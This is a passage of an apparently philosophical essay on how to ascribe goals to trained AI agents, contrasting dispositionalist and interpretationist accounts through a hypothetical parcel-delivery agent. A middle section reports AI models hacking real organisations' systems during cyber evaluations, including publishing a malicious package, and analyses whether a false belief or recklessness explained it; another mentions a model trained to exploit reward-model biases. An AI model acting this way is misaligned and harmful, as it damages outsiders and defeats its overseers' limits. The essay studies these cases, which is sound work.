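The blocked corridor looks like a mask, since the agent would have gone to the red door if the way had been open. But a mask explains only why the parcel did not reach the red door, not why the agent left it at another one. An agent with the full profile would have looked for a different route, and kept the parcel when it saw that the door was not red. These 24 misses therefore count a little against the profile, even if not against the central disposition.

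Poor light does not mask the disposition in the same sense. On Stalnaker's definition, an agent that wants the red door acts in ways that would get it there if its beliefs were true. If the agent mistook a blue door for the red one, it exercised the disposition by walking to the blue door. If it could not tell the doors apart, it never saw the red door, so the condition that triggers the disposition was missing.

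The 10 dark deliveries also give some evidence about the two candidate goals. Poor light explains a miss much better if the agent looks for red than if it heads north, because an agent that steers by compass does not need to tell the doors apart. Without the log, the record of doors reached could not favour either goal. The evidence is weak, because an agent that steers by compass may still need light to find its way along the corridors. The designers would also want to know how often the agent succeeded in equally poor light.

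The remaining six failures happened with an open corridor and good light. If all 960 successes did too, the agent succeeded on 960 of 966 deliveries in those conditions, or 99.4 percent. An agent that chooses its movements partly at random could have a disposition of about that strength and miss six times without anything masking it. The agent may instead have had some other goal on those six occasions, and the log isn't enough to tell which explanation is correct.

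### Excuses that explain too much

Tugby discusses the philosopher Douglas Ehring's imaginary bird of prey, which systematically misses its target and so wounds its prey instead of killing it. By stipulation, the bird's goal is to kill, but what it does, and what it would do at the next encounter, fits the goal of wounding just as well. Tugby points out that the case can be developed so that the bird's behaviour mimics a goal of wounding, or so that something in its surroundings masks its goal of killing.

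Ehring can simply tell us what his bird wants, but nobody can do this for a trained agent. If an agent always leaves its parcels one door to the left of the red door, its designers may say that it wants the red door and has a crooked camera, while a critic may say that it wants the door on the left. They can find out by straightening the camera. If the agent then goes to the red door, the designers were right, but if it adjusts its route and still ends up one door to the left, the critic was right. Similarly, one could test what the bird wants by watching whether it strikes again at a wounded animal or flies off.

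Without such a test, failures are too easy to excuse. Woodfield's proviso about obstacles counts the absence of something essential as an obstacle. This seems reasonable for poor light, since an agent that finds its way by sight needs light. But a determined defender can also claim that something essential must have been missing in the six unexplained misses, because otherwise the agent would have arrived.

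An excuse helps explain a failure if one can state it without mentioning the failure, and if removing the supposed obstacle restores success. The blocked corridor can meet both conditions, because the log records the blockage whether or not the delivery failed, and the designers can clear the corridor and send the agent out again. An "unknown obstacle" meets neither condition, so it is better to leave the six misses unexplained.

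Even a real obstacle may do little to excuse a failure. Tugby reports two examples from the philosopher Lowell Nissen. One person wants to unlock a door but would give up if the lock looked intimidating. Another wants to lift a heavy weight but would pull a muscle as soon as he tried. Tugby treats both as cases in which something removes the goal-directedness at the moment of testing, but the failures differ. The lifter has lost an ability and may want to lift the weight as much as ever, while the person at the door has stopped trying. If the parcel agent turns back at a light cart that it could have pushed aside, "blocked corridor" is a misleading log entry.

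### Budgeting for errors

An interpretationist can ascribe the goal without first sorting the misses. She can treat them all as noise and ask whether the ascription still predicts well enough. Dennett imagines two people, Jones and Brown, who bet on the next item in a series of data. Jones uses a simple pattern and expects many errors. Brown finds some order in what Jones treats as noise, so he makes fewer errors but works harder for each prediction. Both get rich, and Dennett thinks there may be no grounds for calling one of them right and the other wrong.

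With the parcel agent, Jones would say "the red door, with 4 percent noise", and his list of exceptions takes about 302 bits. Brown would say "the red door, unless the corridor is blocked or the light is poor". If the agent missed every time the log shows one of these conditions, Brown has only six deliveries left to list as exceptions:

log₂(number of ways to choose 6 deliveries out of 1,000) + 6 × log₂ 3 ≈ 50 + 10 = 60 bits

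Brown also needs about 54 bits to say which wrong door the agent chose on the other 34 deliveries. That brings his total to 114 bits, far fewer than Jones needs, but it assumes that his audience already has the log. If he has to send that too, marking the 34 deliveries takes about 210 more bits, and his total rises to about 324, which is more than Jones needs. So sorting the misses shortens the description only for someone who already has the log, such as the building's engineer.

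Unlike Woodfield's proviso, counting bits also gives the interpretationist a reason to reject bad excuses. A general rule about blocked corridors covers many misses at once. An excuse invented for a single miss usually takes more bits than listing the miss as an exception, so it makes the description worse. Dennett describes a similar limit when he says that one can refute an interpretation by forcing its defender into "Pickwickian explosion", a chain of ever stranger excuses. In his example, the defender insists that a woman did not believe her gun was loaded, because she thought the bullets were chocolates wrapped in foil, a fantasy the defender then explains by something else.

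Dennett also claims that there may be no fact about which acts were errors. He describes two people who agree exactly about what a device will do but interpret it as two different Turing machines, abstract devices that read and write symbols by fixed rules. Both people think the device sometimes makes errors, but they disagree about which outputs are errors. Dennett says there is no answer to the question of which machine it really is.

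Suppose someone repeatedly enters 60 + 70 into a calculator, and it shows 130 half the time and 30 the other half. One person says it is an adding machine that sometimes drops the hundreds. Another says it is built to keep only the last two digits and sometimes lets the hundreds through. Both expect the same outputs at the same rates. Opening the calculator may not settle which of them is right. An engineer could tighten a wire so that it always shows the hundreds, or cut the wire so that it never does, and only the maker's plan would determine which change was a repair.

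On both the red-door and north-door interpretations, all 40 misses in the training building were errors. But if an agent went to each door half the time once the doors were apart, the two interpretations would count different trips as errors. We cannot use the designers' plan to choose between them, because a trained agent's goal may differ from that plan. A dispositionalist could accept Dennett's verdict here, as she would for the agent that follows colour in bright light and compass direction in dim light.

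### The boy at the lemonade stand

Some mistakes are too orderly to dismiss as noise. In *Dennett on Intentional Systems* (2011, a reprint of a much older paper), Stich objects that the intentional stance treats every system as ideally rational and so cannot describe ordinary bad reasoning. When a boy at a lemonade stand gives him two cents too little change, Stich assumes that the boy is not yet good at sums, rather than that the boy thinks a quarter is worth 23 cents or wants to cheat him.

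In another of his examples, which concerns blame, a safety engineer named Oscar fails to halt an operation that ends in an explosion. His data logically implied an equation that any competent engineer would have recognised as a sign of danger, but nobody could have derived the equation until a mathematician proved a new theorem six months later. An ideally rational agent believes everything that follows from its beliefs, so if Oscar were ideally rational, his failure would mean that he lacked the data or didn't care about the explosion, and neither is true.

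Dennett's answer, which Stich quotes, is that when a prediction fails, we first suppose that the person lacked information or had different priorities, and only then question his rationality. In extreme cases we give up the intentional stance and predict him from the design stance. (Dennett's early paper *Intentional Systems* similarly leaves predicting malfunctions to the physical stance.) Stich replies that this is wrong about familiar mistakes such as the boy's, but grants that it is right about baffling ones. If a man whose job is to evacuate the building sees the warning light, remembers the rule, and says that it never occurred to him to give the order, we start looking for a hidden motive.

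Dennett's account of noise offers a better reply. It treats rationality as an idealisation, and anyone using an idealisation expects some wrong predictions. Even in chess, he says, the intentional stance can usually eliminate only about ninety percent of the legal moves. But if the boy always forgets to carry the one, his errors form a pattern, and calling them noise discards useful information. It is better to relax the assumption of perfect rationality, as MacDermott and colleagues do when they compare an agent with models at every level of success. Stich himself favours a "derationalized" version of Dennett's idea. His objection therefore succeeds against an interpretationism that requires ideal rationality, but not against the view that goals are patterns.

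Dispositionalists face a mild form of the same problem. The boy wants to give the right change and has true beliefs about the coins, but still gives the wrong change. Stalnaker's definition allows for his mistake only because it requires actions that would *tend* to satisfy the desire.

### Not trying and not being able

A bad result may come from an agent that does its best or from a capable one that makes little effort. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, separate the two by measuring how far an agent uses the abilities it has. In words, their score is:

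goal-directedness = (actual result − random result) / (result with full use of its abilities − random result)

An agent that does everything it can scores 1, even if it fails. An agent that does no better than chance scores 0.

It is difficult to find out what a model would achieve if it fully used its abilities. In one task, language models had to choose two virtual blocks to build the tallest possible tower. They could measure each block as often as they liked, but the measurements were unreliable. The researchers first had each model only estimate one block's height and recorded its errors. They then simulated a builder that makes errors of the same size but always picks the two blocks with the greatest estimated heights. For example, if (with invented figures) random choice gave towers of 15 cm on average, the simulated builder 17 cm and the model 16 cm, the model would score (16 − 15)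 / (17 − 15) = 0.5.

Everitt and colleagues tested eight models in March and April 2025, and newer models have since overtaken all of them. Most did not use their abilities fully. Every model took fewer measurements when estimating heights was part of a larger task than when it was the whole task. Gemini 1.5 Pro measured each block once, wrote that it should probably measure again, and started building anyway. On a harder task, no model performed perfectly, but two scored very high because they built about as well as their separate abilities allowed. Telling one model to "really go for it" improved its results, but they were still well below what it could have achieved.

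These results are clearer evidence of unused ability than of lack of effort. Everitt and colleagues assume that the models understood how the small jobs fitted into the large one, and the models' written reasoning mostly supports this. They also point out that developers may have trained the models to keep their answers short or finish promptly. If so, a model that stops measuring early may be putting brevity ahead of the assigned task, which would look like not trying.

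The same method would help with the parcel agent's 10 deliveries in the dark. If the agent can identify the red door in that light when that is its only task, lack of ability does not explain the misses.

Arghal and colleagues also checked whether their grid-walking model failed because of false beliefs, using the map they had decoded from inside it. On average, 57.9 percent of the moves that were wrong on the real grid would have been right on the decoded map. This suggests that the model often moved sensibly according to a mistaken picture of the grid. But chance would produce some of these matches, and overall the decoded map fitted the model's moves slightly less well than the real grid did. Simple attempts to change the moves by altering the model's internal activity also did not work reliably, so it is uncertain whether the decoded map guides the model.

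In another test, Arghal and colleagues put a useless key in the grid, and 75 percent of the model's wrong moves went towards it. They suspect that the model had learned to associate keys with progress in games. Such errors matter for both accounts, because errors that mostly go in one direction may reflect a second goal, or at least a habit that competes with the first goal.

### Did the models think it was a simulation?

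In 2026 the difference between a false belief and a lack of concern began to matter in practice. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes how its Claude models broke into the real systems of three organisations during capture-the-flag tests, in which a model has to break into a practice machine and find a secret. The models were told that there was no internet access, but a setup mistake had left the connection open.

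Anthropic at first attributed the attacks to the models' false belief that their targets were part of the simulation. In September, Anthropic withdrew that explanation in *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* and added a fourth incident. It now thinks the models interpreted the evidence in a biased way and acted recklessly, meaning that they kept pursuing the task even when this could do harm.

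Correcting a false belief should end the conduct if the belief explains it, but should change little if the model cares little about harm. Anthropic ran a test close to this on the first three incidents. It cut the record of each at a chosen point, altered the model's earlier inputs or reasoning, and let the model continue from there many times.

| Model | What Anthropic changed | What the model then did |
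|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | Added signs that the system was real | Went ahead about 45 percent of the time, as before |
| Claude Mythos 5 | Added a flat statement that the host was on the public internet | Never used its original route; in 22 percent of runs, looked for a simulated one |
| Internal research model | Began its reasoning with a statement that the situation was real | Backed off every time, compared with 5.5 percent before |
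| Claude Opus 4.7 | Added a record showing that the company had existed for years | Engaged with the real site in about 67 percent of runs, compared with 69 percent before |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Added a notice forbidding access | Engaged with it in about 23 percent of runs, mostly just to read |

A false belief that it had permission explains a good deal of Opus 4.7's behavior. The model generally said that the company was real but that the exercise allowed it to attack. It was careless about this belief. It hardly ever asked who had given permission, and when Anthropic asked, it always admitted that nobody had.

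The research model's belief that it was in a replica of the internet also mattered. The model tested this belief at length, and in the original run it stopped once it recognised a real company. When Anthropic offered it a way to abandon the task without penalty just after its assigned target had shut down, it always accepted. But its goal of finishing the task seems to have influenced the belief. When given unmistakable evidence that its surroundings were real, the model attacked nothing and looked for other targets that might be simulated.

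Mythos 5 is the hardest case. It published a malicious package on PyPI, the public repository from which most Python programmers install software, and 15 outside systems installed it. In its written reasoning, it kept calling the internet a simulation. Yet when Anthropic showed the same evidence piece by piece to separate copies of the model, the copies classified 79 percent of it as coming from real systems. During the incident, the model clearly labelled evidence as real in about 1 percent of its steps. Adding signs of reality at the point where the model committed to the plan raised the share of runs in which it said the target might be real from about 11 to 88 percent, but it went ahead as often as before.

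A dispositionalist would compare Mythos 5 with Ellen, who believes a rule of Spanish grammar in some respects and not in others. The model was disposed to say that it was in a simulation and to reason from that, but also to recognise the evidence as real when it saw that evidence out of context. It was about twice as likely to admit possible harm when told that its answer was private. There may be no further answer to whether it *really* believed in the simulation, but it had a strong disposition to finish the task, and a disposition to spare outsiders that appeared reliably only when it was told explicitly that they were real.

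An interpretationist would look for the combination of beliefs and goals that best predicts all these runs. Suppose, as a simplification, that the model goes ahead whenever

B > p × H

where B is how much it values finishing the task, H is how bad it considers harm to outsiders, and p is how probable it thinks it is that they are real. One run cannot separate a low p from a low H. Changing p can. If the model goes ahead when p is one half and stops when p is 1 (again invented figures), H must lie between B and 2B. It would then count an attack on a real company as less than twice as bad as failing an exercise. That is one way to say precisely what recklessness is, and it does not require any wish to do harm.

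But this interpretation treats the model as more rational than it was. When Anthropic inserted a reminder about which systems were in scope, Mythos 5 stopped immediately 90 percent of the time if the reminder was the last thing it had read, but only 40 percent of the time if three of its own turns had followed the reminder. A rational agent should have given the same instruction the same weight in both cases. Anthropic suspects a "momentum effect", in which the model continues a course of action because it has already begun it. Stich's advice to describe bad reasoning as bad reasoning, without inventing a belief or preference to make sense of it, applies here.

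Stich also argues that natural selection favours useful beliefs, which need not be true. Training might similarly have favoured the belief that "this is only a simulation", which is convenient for a model rewarded for finishing tasks. Anthropic found milder forms of biased reasoning during training, but they did not become more common as training went on, which counts against the simplest version of this idea.

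Dispositionalists and interpretationists would both treat these altered runs as their best evidence, although each run inherits the original's earlier steps and may partly continue what the model was already doing. Neither would take the model's own explanation as final, since giving explanations is only part of its behaviour. Both would give less weight to Anthropic's readings of the model's internal activity. In 19 percent of the steps where Mythos 5 explicitly called its surroundings simulated, one tool picked up a signal that they were real. A representational realist might hope to find the model's true belief in that signal. A dispositionalist would treat it as a clue to the causal base, and an interpretationist would care about it if it helped to predict what the model will do. Anthropic considers it weak evidence because the tool's output can include fabrications.

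In a safe simulation of the incidents, Mythos 5 took at least one severely harmful action in 82 percent of 150 runs, and each time it treated the situation as fake in some way. This time it was right, so these runs cannot show what it would have done if it had believed the people and systems were real.

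## What makes a goal one goal and not another

An observer who blames an agent's errors on a second goal must be able to tell one goal from two. The parcel agent has many dispositions. It turns south when it sees the red door there, tries the stairs when a corridor is shut, slows down on wet floors, and returns to its charger when its battery runs low. Something must make the first two part of the goal of reaching the red door and exclude the last. It is also unclear how finely to divide goals, since the agent's goal might be to reach that particular red door, any red door, or any red door with a brass handle.

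### Curry's argument for interpreters

A dispositionalist about belief has to say which of a person's dispositions belong to a given belief, and how people with different dispositions can share one. *How Beliefs are like Colors* (Curry 2021) illustrates both problems with Delia, who believes that her mug contains hot coffee. She is disposed to blow on the coffee and to sneeze when she puts the mug down next to a vase of daisies, but the sneezing has nothing to do with her belief. Her three-year-old son Roger and the barista, Mo, have the same belief about the mug but rather different dispositions. Only Mo is apt to feel proud of the coffee's temperature, and only Roger is apt to conclude that every cup in the café is scarily hot.

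Curry (2023), in *Why dispositionalism needs interpretivism*, turns this problem into an argument that dispositionalists cannot do without interpreters. He discusses only belief. Applied to goals, the argument would run as follows:

1. To have a goal is to have the appropriate dispositions, so a dispositionalist needs a principled criterion for which dispositions are appropriate.
2. Suppose the criterion is that the dispositions all arise from a particular inner state. Then having the goal amounts to being in that state, and dispositionalism has turned into a theory of inner states.
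3. The only other workable criterion is fit with an interpreter's model of how a system with that goal would tend to act.
4. Goals therefore depend on interpreters' models, and without interpreters there would be no goals.

Curry thinks Schwitzgebel is already committed to the conclusion, because a dispositional stereotype is a model of this kind. He compares beliefs to nutrients. A peach would contain the same chemicals if nothing could digest it, but there would be no reason to call any of them nutrients. Similarly, people in a world without interpreters would have the same dispositions, but nothing would bind those dispositions into beliefs.

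### Dispositionalism without interpreters

Krzysztof Poslajko, the philosopher whose criticism Curry was answering, thinks dispositionalists should leave interpreters out of their account. He mainly objects that Curry has not explained how interpretation makes anything a belief. People may ascribe beliefs by comparing one another with a model, but someone who thinks beliefs are sentences stored in the brain could accept this as an account of how we guess at the sentences, and someone who thinks beliefs are a useful fiction could accept it too. The comparison with nutrients does not help much, because the idea of being nutritious seems to imply that some organism could use the food, while it is far from obvious that a belief needs somebody to ascribe it.

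Poslajko also resists an argument from disagreement. Curry imagines a priest and a deacon who know all the same facts about a parishioner but use different models of belief, so they disagree about whether she believes Jesus rose from the dead. Curry says both may be right, each relative to his own model. Poslajko replies that one could just as well say the ascription is neither true nor false, as Schwitzgebel does with in-between cases. He admits that a dispositionalist would still have to work out the details, but thinks this is a more modest task than explaining how models create beliefs.

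In response, Curry accepts that beliefs could not exist without interpreters and challenges dispositionalists to name another criterion. So the dispute depends on whether his premises allow one.

The first premise seems right, although Owens (2014), a doctoral thesis on dispositionalism, suggests a way to avoid it. On this view, ascribing mental states to someone describes her overall dispositional profile rather than asserting that she fits a separate stereotype for each state. If so, nobody has to sort her dispositions into groups, one for each state. That may be enough for a novelist, but an engineer who wants to remove an agent's interest in the north door and leave everything else alone has to know which dispositions belong to that interest.

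The second premise is too strong. Curry is right that dispositionalism collapses if the same type of inner state must underlie a goal in every system that has it. But the causal base can be used more modestly, to find out which dispositions belong together within a single agent. Suppose that damaging one part of the parcel agent's network stopped the agent from following the red door and from trying the stairs, but did not change its behavior on wet floors. That would be a reason to group the first two dispositions together. The goal would still be the dispositions, not the base. This criterion works better for machines than for people, since nobody can run such tests on a person at will. However, it does not determine what the goal is aimed at.

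Bantegnie, in *Dispositionalism and Realism*, challenges the third premise by suggesting that we ask whether the dispositions cluster together in a lawlike way, and leave the answer to scientific psychology. This test doesn't involve an interpreter's model. Poslajko, in *Defending Minimal Non-Realism*, a 2026 reply to Bantegnie, Curry and other critics, finds the proposal attractive but thinks there is little evidence that belief-dispositions cluster in this way. He thinks that the people who hold a given belief are more like valves, which share hardly any properties beyond those the word implies, than like predators, which apparently share many more.

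Researchers could test whether agents that seek the red door are like valves or like predators. They could train several hundred agents to take parcels to a red door, then check whether the ones that follow the door around a repainted building also tend to keep their parcels when they reach a wrong door. If they do, the goal is a natural grouping, whether or not any interpreter has ever thought of it.

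Curry's *Beliefs Are Real(ly for Social Animals)*, part of the same exchange, explains the similarity differently. Jan and Lena both believe that Poland will qualify for the World Cup. Curry says they are alike in that they both act, think and feel in ways that fit their friend Alicja's model of that belief, which helps her predict, among other things, how they will bet. But her model could hardly predict their bets unless their dispositions did cluster. Curry can say that people shape one another to fit the models they share, for example by teaching and enforcing norms, so the models help to produce the clustering. That is plausible for Jan and Lena, and perhaps for a chatbot whose answers people have graded. It doesn't obviously apply to the parcel agent, which nobody trained to be easy to interpret.

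Goals also have a criterion that beliefs lack. Stalnaker's definition of desire identifies dispositions by the outcome they would tend to produce if the agent's beliefs were true. Turning south and trying the stairs both tend to get the parcel to the red door. Slowing down on wet floors also helps, but it would help just as much with any other destination, so it is not specific to this goal. An observer is needed to put the outcome into words, but the dispositions would lead there without one. Curry finds Marcus's similar definition of belief a fine first gloss, but too imprecise to separate one belief from another. This objection, like Moore and Botterill's complaint about stereotypes, is more persuasive for belief than for goals. Stalnaker's definition does still leave too many candidates for the goal, because the same movements lead to the red door, to a door, and to the end of the delivery.

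### What training selected for

Selection history might rule out some candidate goals. The philosopher Ruth Millikan holds that what a creature believes depends on what evolution selected its inner mechanisms to do, and not only on its present dispositions. By analogy, a trained agent's goal would be the outcome for which training selected its dispositions.

Curry has general reservations about defining beliefs by their history, as Millikan does. He also argues that beliefs, as people ascribe them in everyday life, evolved along with the ability to ascribe them, so even a historical account of belief has to refer to interpreters. This second argument is weak for the parcel agent, because its reward depended on doors and not on what anybody thought of it.

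The bigger difficulty is that the red door was always the north door, so training selected equally for reaching either. Even if the agent always went north in repainted buildings, with the red door in plain sight, its training history would give no reason to describe its goal as the north door rather than the red one.

History also seems to be the wrong kind of fact to settle which goals an agent has. Suppose a programmer typed numbers at random and happened to produce an exact copy of the trained network. The copy would do everything the original does, but on the historical criterion it would have no goals. Neither a dispositionalist nor an interpretationist of Dennett's kind can accept this. Both can still use an agent's training as evidence about which dispositions it probably has.

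### Goals with no human counterpart

The stereotypes that Schwitzgebel and Curry appeal to mostly come from folk psychology, the everyday practice of explaining what people do by what they think and want. People have a stereotype for somebody who wants a beer, but not for the language model that recommended films and put populations in brackets after researchers trained it to exploit the biases of reward models. It is therefore unclear whose stereotype decides whether the model had the goal of exploiting those biases.

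The nearest human stereotype, perhaps that of a student who writes whatever the examiner likes, would have misled anyone who relied on it. Most such students would stop once the exams were over, but the model kept exploiting the biases after its training ended.

Curry's view is more flexible here than Schwitzgebel's appeal to folk stereotypes, because he thinks people can build models of new beliefs as they need them. He also thinks that different interpreters can be right about different things. A chimpanzee has one set of beliefs for a human observer and may have another for a fellow chimpanzee. By the same reasoning, an auditor who knew about reward models could truly ascribe the hidden objective, while an ordinary user could truly ascribe only a fondness for films. If nobody had ever thought of such an objective, the model seemingly would not have had it. This is hard to accept, because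 undiscovered goals are the ones that safety researchers most want to find. Curry could reply that people have a general model of wanting something and can apply it to any object, even one nobody has considered yet. Undiscovered goals would then be possible, but interpreters would contribute very little to them.

Dennett's real-patterns version avoids the problem because Dennett counts a pattern as real even if nobody can state it. He was less consistent in an earlier book, quoted by Curry, where he says that belief patterns are objective, but also that they consist partly of our own reactions and are "made to order for our narcissistic concerns". Nobody has yet reacted to a machine goal that nobody has noticed, so the definition in terms of bits is better for such goals.

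The human stereotype may also be too strict. Poslajko describes a robot that is "a mix of a chatbot and a Roomba" (a robot vacuum cleaner). It answers questions and uses its answers to steer towards aims set by someone else. He doubts that it has beliefs, because it lacks the rich set of other dispositions that believers have, especially motivations or plans of its own. He says Schwitzgebel would require less. If having a goal required an equally rich set of dispositions, the parcel agent would have no goals. But Poslajko's standard is for belief, and applying it requires already being able to tell when a system has motivations. Using it for goals without a separate argument would be a mistake.

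### Ella and the two thermometers

Even if we have settled which dispositions matter, two interpreters could still describe them differently, and it is not obvious when the difference matters.

Dennett brings back Jones and Brown, the two men who bet on a series of data, as interpreters of a woman named Ella. They agree on the general shape of her beliefs and desires, but each idealises them in his own way, so they sometimes bet differently on what she will do. Each man wins some of these bets, but the results would not help either improve his interpretation. Then Brown predicts that Ella will decide to kill herself, and Jones predicts that she will not.

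According to Dennett, even her death would not necessarily show that Brown had the better interpretation. Jones can treat the failed prediction as noise, just as Brown did when he was wrong about what she would order in a restaurant. Someone who examined her last moments closely would find evidence for Brown's prediction, but only in physical details that both men had agreed to ignore. Dennett concludes that one life can contain two different but equally real patterns, with no deeper fact to make one interpreter right and the other wrong.

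Davidson accepts that rival interpretations can be equally good, but he sees nothing troubling in it. The air can be at 32 degrees Fahrenheit and at 0 degrees Celsius without contradiction, since these are two ways of reporting one temperature. Anyone can convert between them:

F = 1.8 × C + 32

Dennett thinks the analogy with temperature scales is flawed. Forecasts about whether a pond will freeze never differ according to whether they are based on Fahrenheit or Celsius readings, but Brown and Jones make different forecasts about Ella.

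Machine goals can differ in either way. Abel and Ho (2026), in *The syntax and semantics of goals*, separate the form of a goal from its meaning. By a classic result of von Neumann and Morgenstern, two utility functions express the same preferences if one can convert between them by a formula of the same type as the one for temperatures:

u′ = a × u + b, where a is greater than 0

One function might give the red door a score of 1 and every other door 0, while another gives the red door 10 and every other door 3. The second function is the first multiplied by 7, plus 3. Both rank all the doors, and all gambles between doors, in the same order, so they describe the same goal, just as Fahrenheit and Celsius readings can describe the same temperature. "Reach the red door" and "reach the north door" are different goals even if the north door is currently red, because they would call for different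 routes if a different door were painted red instead.

Curry alters Ella's case so that Brown and Jones know all her dispositions and predict her equally well. Jones is convinced that evolution has made people unable to believe they ought to end their lives, so he describes Ella as confused about what she believes. Brown takes her at her word. Curry concludes that she believes one thing for Brown and another for Jones. His version seems closer to Davidson's thermometers than to Dennett's example, because the two men no longer expect her to do different things. A dispositionalist can say that they disagree only about how to use the word "believes".

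A dispositionalist would treat Dennett's original case differently. On her view, Ella is or is not disposed to kill herself at any given moment, or is disposed to some degree, and one of the two interpretations may match this fact better than the other. It may still be vague whether Ella's whole profile of dispositions fits the label "wants to die". The dispositionalist therefore sees one determinate profile with a vague label, whereas Dennett sees several real patterns. Dennett could accept that the profile exists, but he would probably say that a complete list of what Ella would do is more like the bit map than like an interpretation of her.

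### A hundred altered layouts

Suppose the parcel agent's designers repaint the building 100 times, never putting the red door on the north side, and send the agent out once in each layout. In 70 layouts, the agent can't see the red door when it chooses a corridor, and it goes to the north door every time. In the other 30, it can see the red door. It goes there 25 times, and 5 times it goes to a door that is neither red nor north.

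A bare list of the doors takes 200 bits. The table gives the number of bits needed to list each description's exceptions, calculated as for the training record. These bits specify which deliveries were exceptions, then which door the agent chose instead.

| Description | Exceptions | Calculation | Bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| "The red door" | 75 | 77.7 + 118.9 | about 197 |
| "The north door" | 30 | 84.6 + 47.5 | about 132 |
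| "The red door if in view, otherwise the north door" | 5 | 26.2 + 7.9 | about 34, plus the extra clause |

"The red door" does not shorten the message, because the 3 bits it appears to save are outweighed by the nearly 7 bits needed to give the number of exceptions, which could be anything from 0 to 100. An agent that picked doors at random would also reach the red door about 25 times in 100. So seeking the red door is not a real pattern over all the layouts together.

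But in the 30 layouts where the red door is in view, listing the deliveries takes 60 bits, while describing them as "the red door" with five exceptions takes about 25. Whether the agent's behaviour contains this pattern therefore depends on which deliveries one looks at.

The longest description is best as long as its extra clause takes fewer bits than the 98 it saves compared with "the north door", and a few words should take fewer than that. This assumes that the receiver already has the floor plans, which show where the red door was and whether the agent could see it. Sending this information would take another 132 bits, and then plain "north" would be the best description. The assumption is reasonable because we ascribe goals to predict what a system will do in a situation we already know about.

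A dispositionalist can readily describe the agent's profile. The agent goes north when it cannot see the red door, and goes to the door about five times in six when it can. She need not give a yes or no answer to whether it has the goal of reaching the red door, because that label is vague and fits the profile in some respects but not in others.

An interpretationist finds two real patterns in the same 100 deliveries, "north" and "red if in view, otherwise north". The second is better, because it predicts 95 deliveries correctly and the first only 70, whereas Brown's and Jones's interpretations of Ella were equally good. Still, someone who has no floor plan and just wants to know where to wait for a parcel may reasonably settle for "north".

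Even the best description is open to two readings. The agent may prefer the red door but accept the north door when it sees no red one. Or it may want only the red door and believe, unless it sees otherwise, that the red door is on the north side, as it was in training. Both readings predict that the agent will go to the same doors, so a record of its choices cannot show which reading is right. Its behaviour on arrival might, because an agent that wants only the red door should keep its parcel when it sees that the north door is another colour. A dispositionalist has already included this disposition in the profile for the red door, but an interpretationist has to add it to her data before she can say whether the agent has one goal or two.

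For a closer parallel to Ella, suppose that another agent goes to the red door in 50 of the altered layouts and to the north door in the other 50, and nobody can find a rule behind its choices. "Red" and "north" now take about 176 bits each, so both are shorter than the bare list, yet they predict different doors for every delivery. But "red or north", with one bit per delivery to specify which, takes only 100 bits. Somebody who knew both Brown's and Jones's interpretations could likewise bet heavily when they agreed and cautiously when they did not. Dennett might object that such a mixture does not describe a rational agent with one set of beliefs and goals. That seems right, but it means that compression alone does not determine which patterns count as goals, because the pattern must also make sense as something an agent could be trying to do.

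### How much detail belongs in a goal

"The red door if in view, otherwise the north door" is already more detailed than most goals people talk about, and an observer could keep adding details. Rajcic and Søgaard think this is one reason why nobody can measure goal-directedness objectively. A mouse running towards a piece of cheese may want that piece, any piece of cheese, only to stop being hungry, or to claim the cheese now and eat it later. More generally, they ask how one could distinguish a goal made up of conditions p₁ to pₙ from a goal that adds another condition, pₙ₊₁, as winning a tennis match within a certain number of minutes adds to winning it. They think researchers face the same problem whether they study behaviour or look inside the system.

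The best reply is that most extra conditions change what the system would do. Rajcic and Søgaard ask whether the mouse would run after a new piece of cheese that replaced the old one, and an experimenter can replace the cheese and watch. To find out whether the parcel agent wants a red door with a brass handle, its designers can fit a steel handle. If the agent goes there just as readily, the brass handle was never part of its goal. If two descriptions predict the same behavior in every possible situation, dispositionalists and interpretationists can both treat them as two ways of writing down one goal, like the two sets of scores for the doors. Only a representational realist has a reason to look for a further difference, in how the system represents what it is pursuing.

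Nobody could run every such test, because there is always another condition to add. But a carpenter who measures a table to the nearest millimetre has still measured it, and her choice of unit doesn't make the table's length a matter of opinion. Rajcic and Søgaard are open to using measures of goal-directedness as practical tools, if people state their assumptions and use the measures in suitable settings. The reply needs to add only that the answers are about the system once somebody has fixed the level of detail, though it does not show that one level is correct.

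Choosing the finest possible level would be a mistake, as Poslajko explains for belief. He believed that Birmingham is north of Oxford before he had visited either city, and he still believes it now that his memories of England are fading. One could divide beliefs so finely that he has held several different ones over that time, but then no two people would ever believe the same thing. And if we define a belief by someone's exact behavioural dispositions, we cannot use the belief to explain those dispositions without arguing in a circle. Goals have the same problem. If every difference in behaviour made a different goal, "it went south because it wanted the red door" would mean only that it went south because it was the sort of agent that goes south in such cases.

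An interpretationist seems to have a rule for how much detail to include in a goal, which a dispositionalist lacks. She can include a detail if it saves more bits in describing the record than it takes to state. "If in view" passes this test easily and "with a brass handle" fails it. But the result depends on the length of the record. Suppose a clause takes 30 bits to state and saves a tenth of a bit per delivery. Over 100 deliveries it saves only 10 bits, so it is not worth including, but over 1,000 deliveries it saves 100 bits and is. If goals can exist before anyone acts on them, the data must include everything the agent would do. The number of deliveries then has no limit, so every reliable detail eventually saves more bits than it takes to state, and the best description grows until it is the agent's whole dispositional profile.

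An interpretationist who wants a description as short as "it wants the red door" has to decide how much noise to tolerate. Dennett accepts that observers choose between rival patterns on pragmatic grounds. A dispositionalist makes much the same choice when she decides how much of the dispositional profile an agent must have before she says it has the goal.

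## What each account predicts when conditions change

Suppose nobody has tested the parcel agent in a repainted building. It is about to set off in one where the red door is now on the south side, and an observer has said that its goal is the red door. She needs to know what her claim implies about where the agent will go, what would justify relying on the claim in this building, and what to say about it if the agent goes north.

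### Betting on the south side

A dispositionalist's ascription already covers repainted buildings, including the new one, unless she has excluded them. If the agent looks at all four doors and still goes north, the ascription was false, or at best too broad, unless she has separate evidence of a mask or a false belief.

The definition of a goal can't make her confident beforehand, but she can test the agent in a sample of the conditions it will meet. By a rule of thumb, if it succeeds in all of n randomly chosen layouts, she can be 95 percent confident that its failure rate across the range she sampled from is below about 3/n. Sixty successes in sixty layouts would put that rate below about 5 percent. The estimate doesn't cover layouts outside that range. The thousand training deliveries all took place in one layout, so they count as a sample of one when she is judging how the agent will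 do in others. She also has to assume that the causal base stays the same, so if the designers retrain the agent, she may have to repeat the tests.

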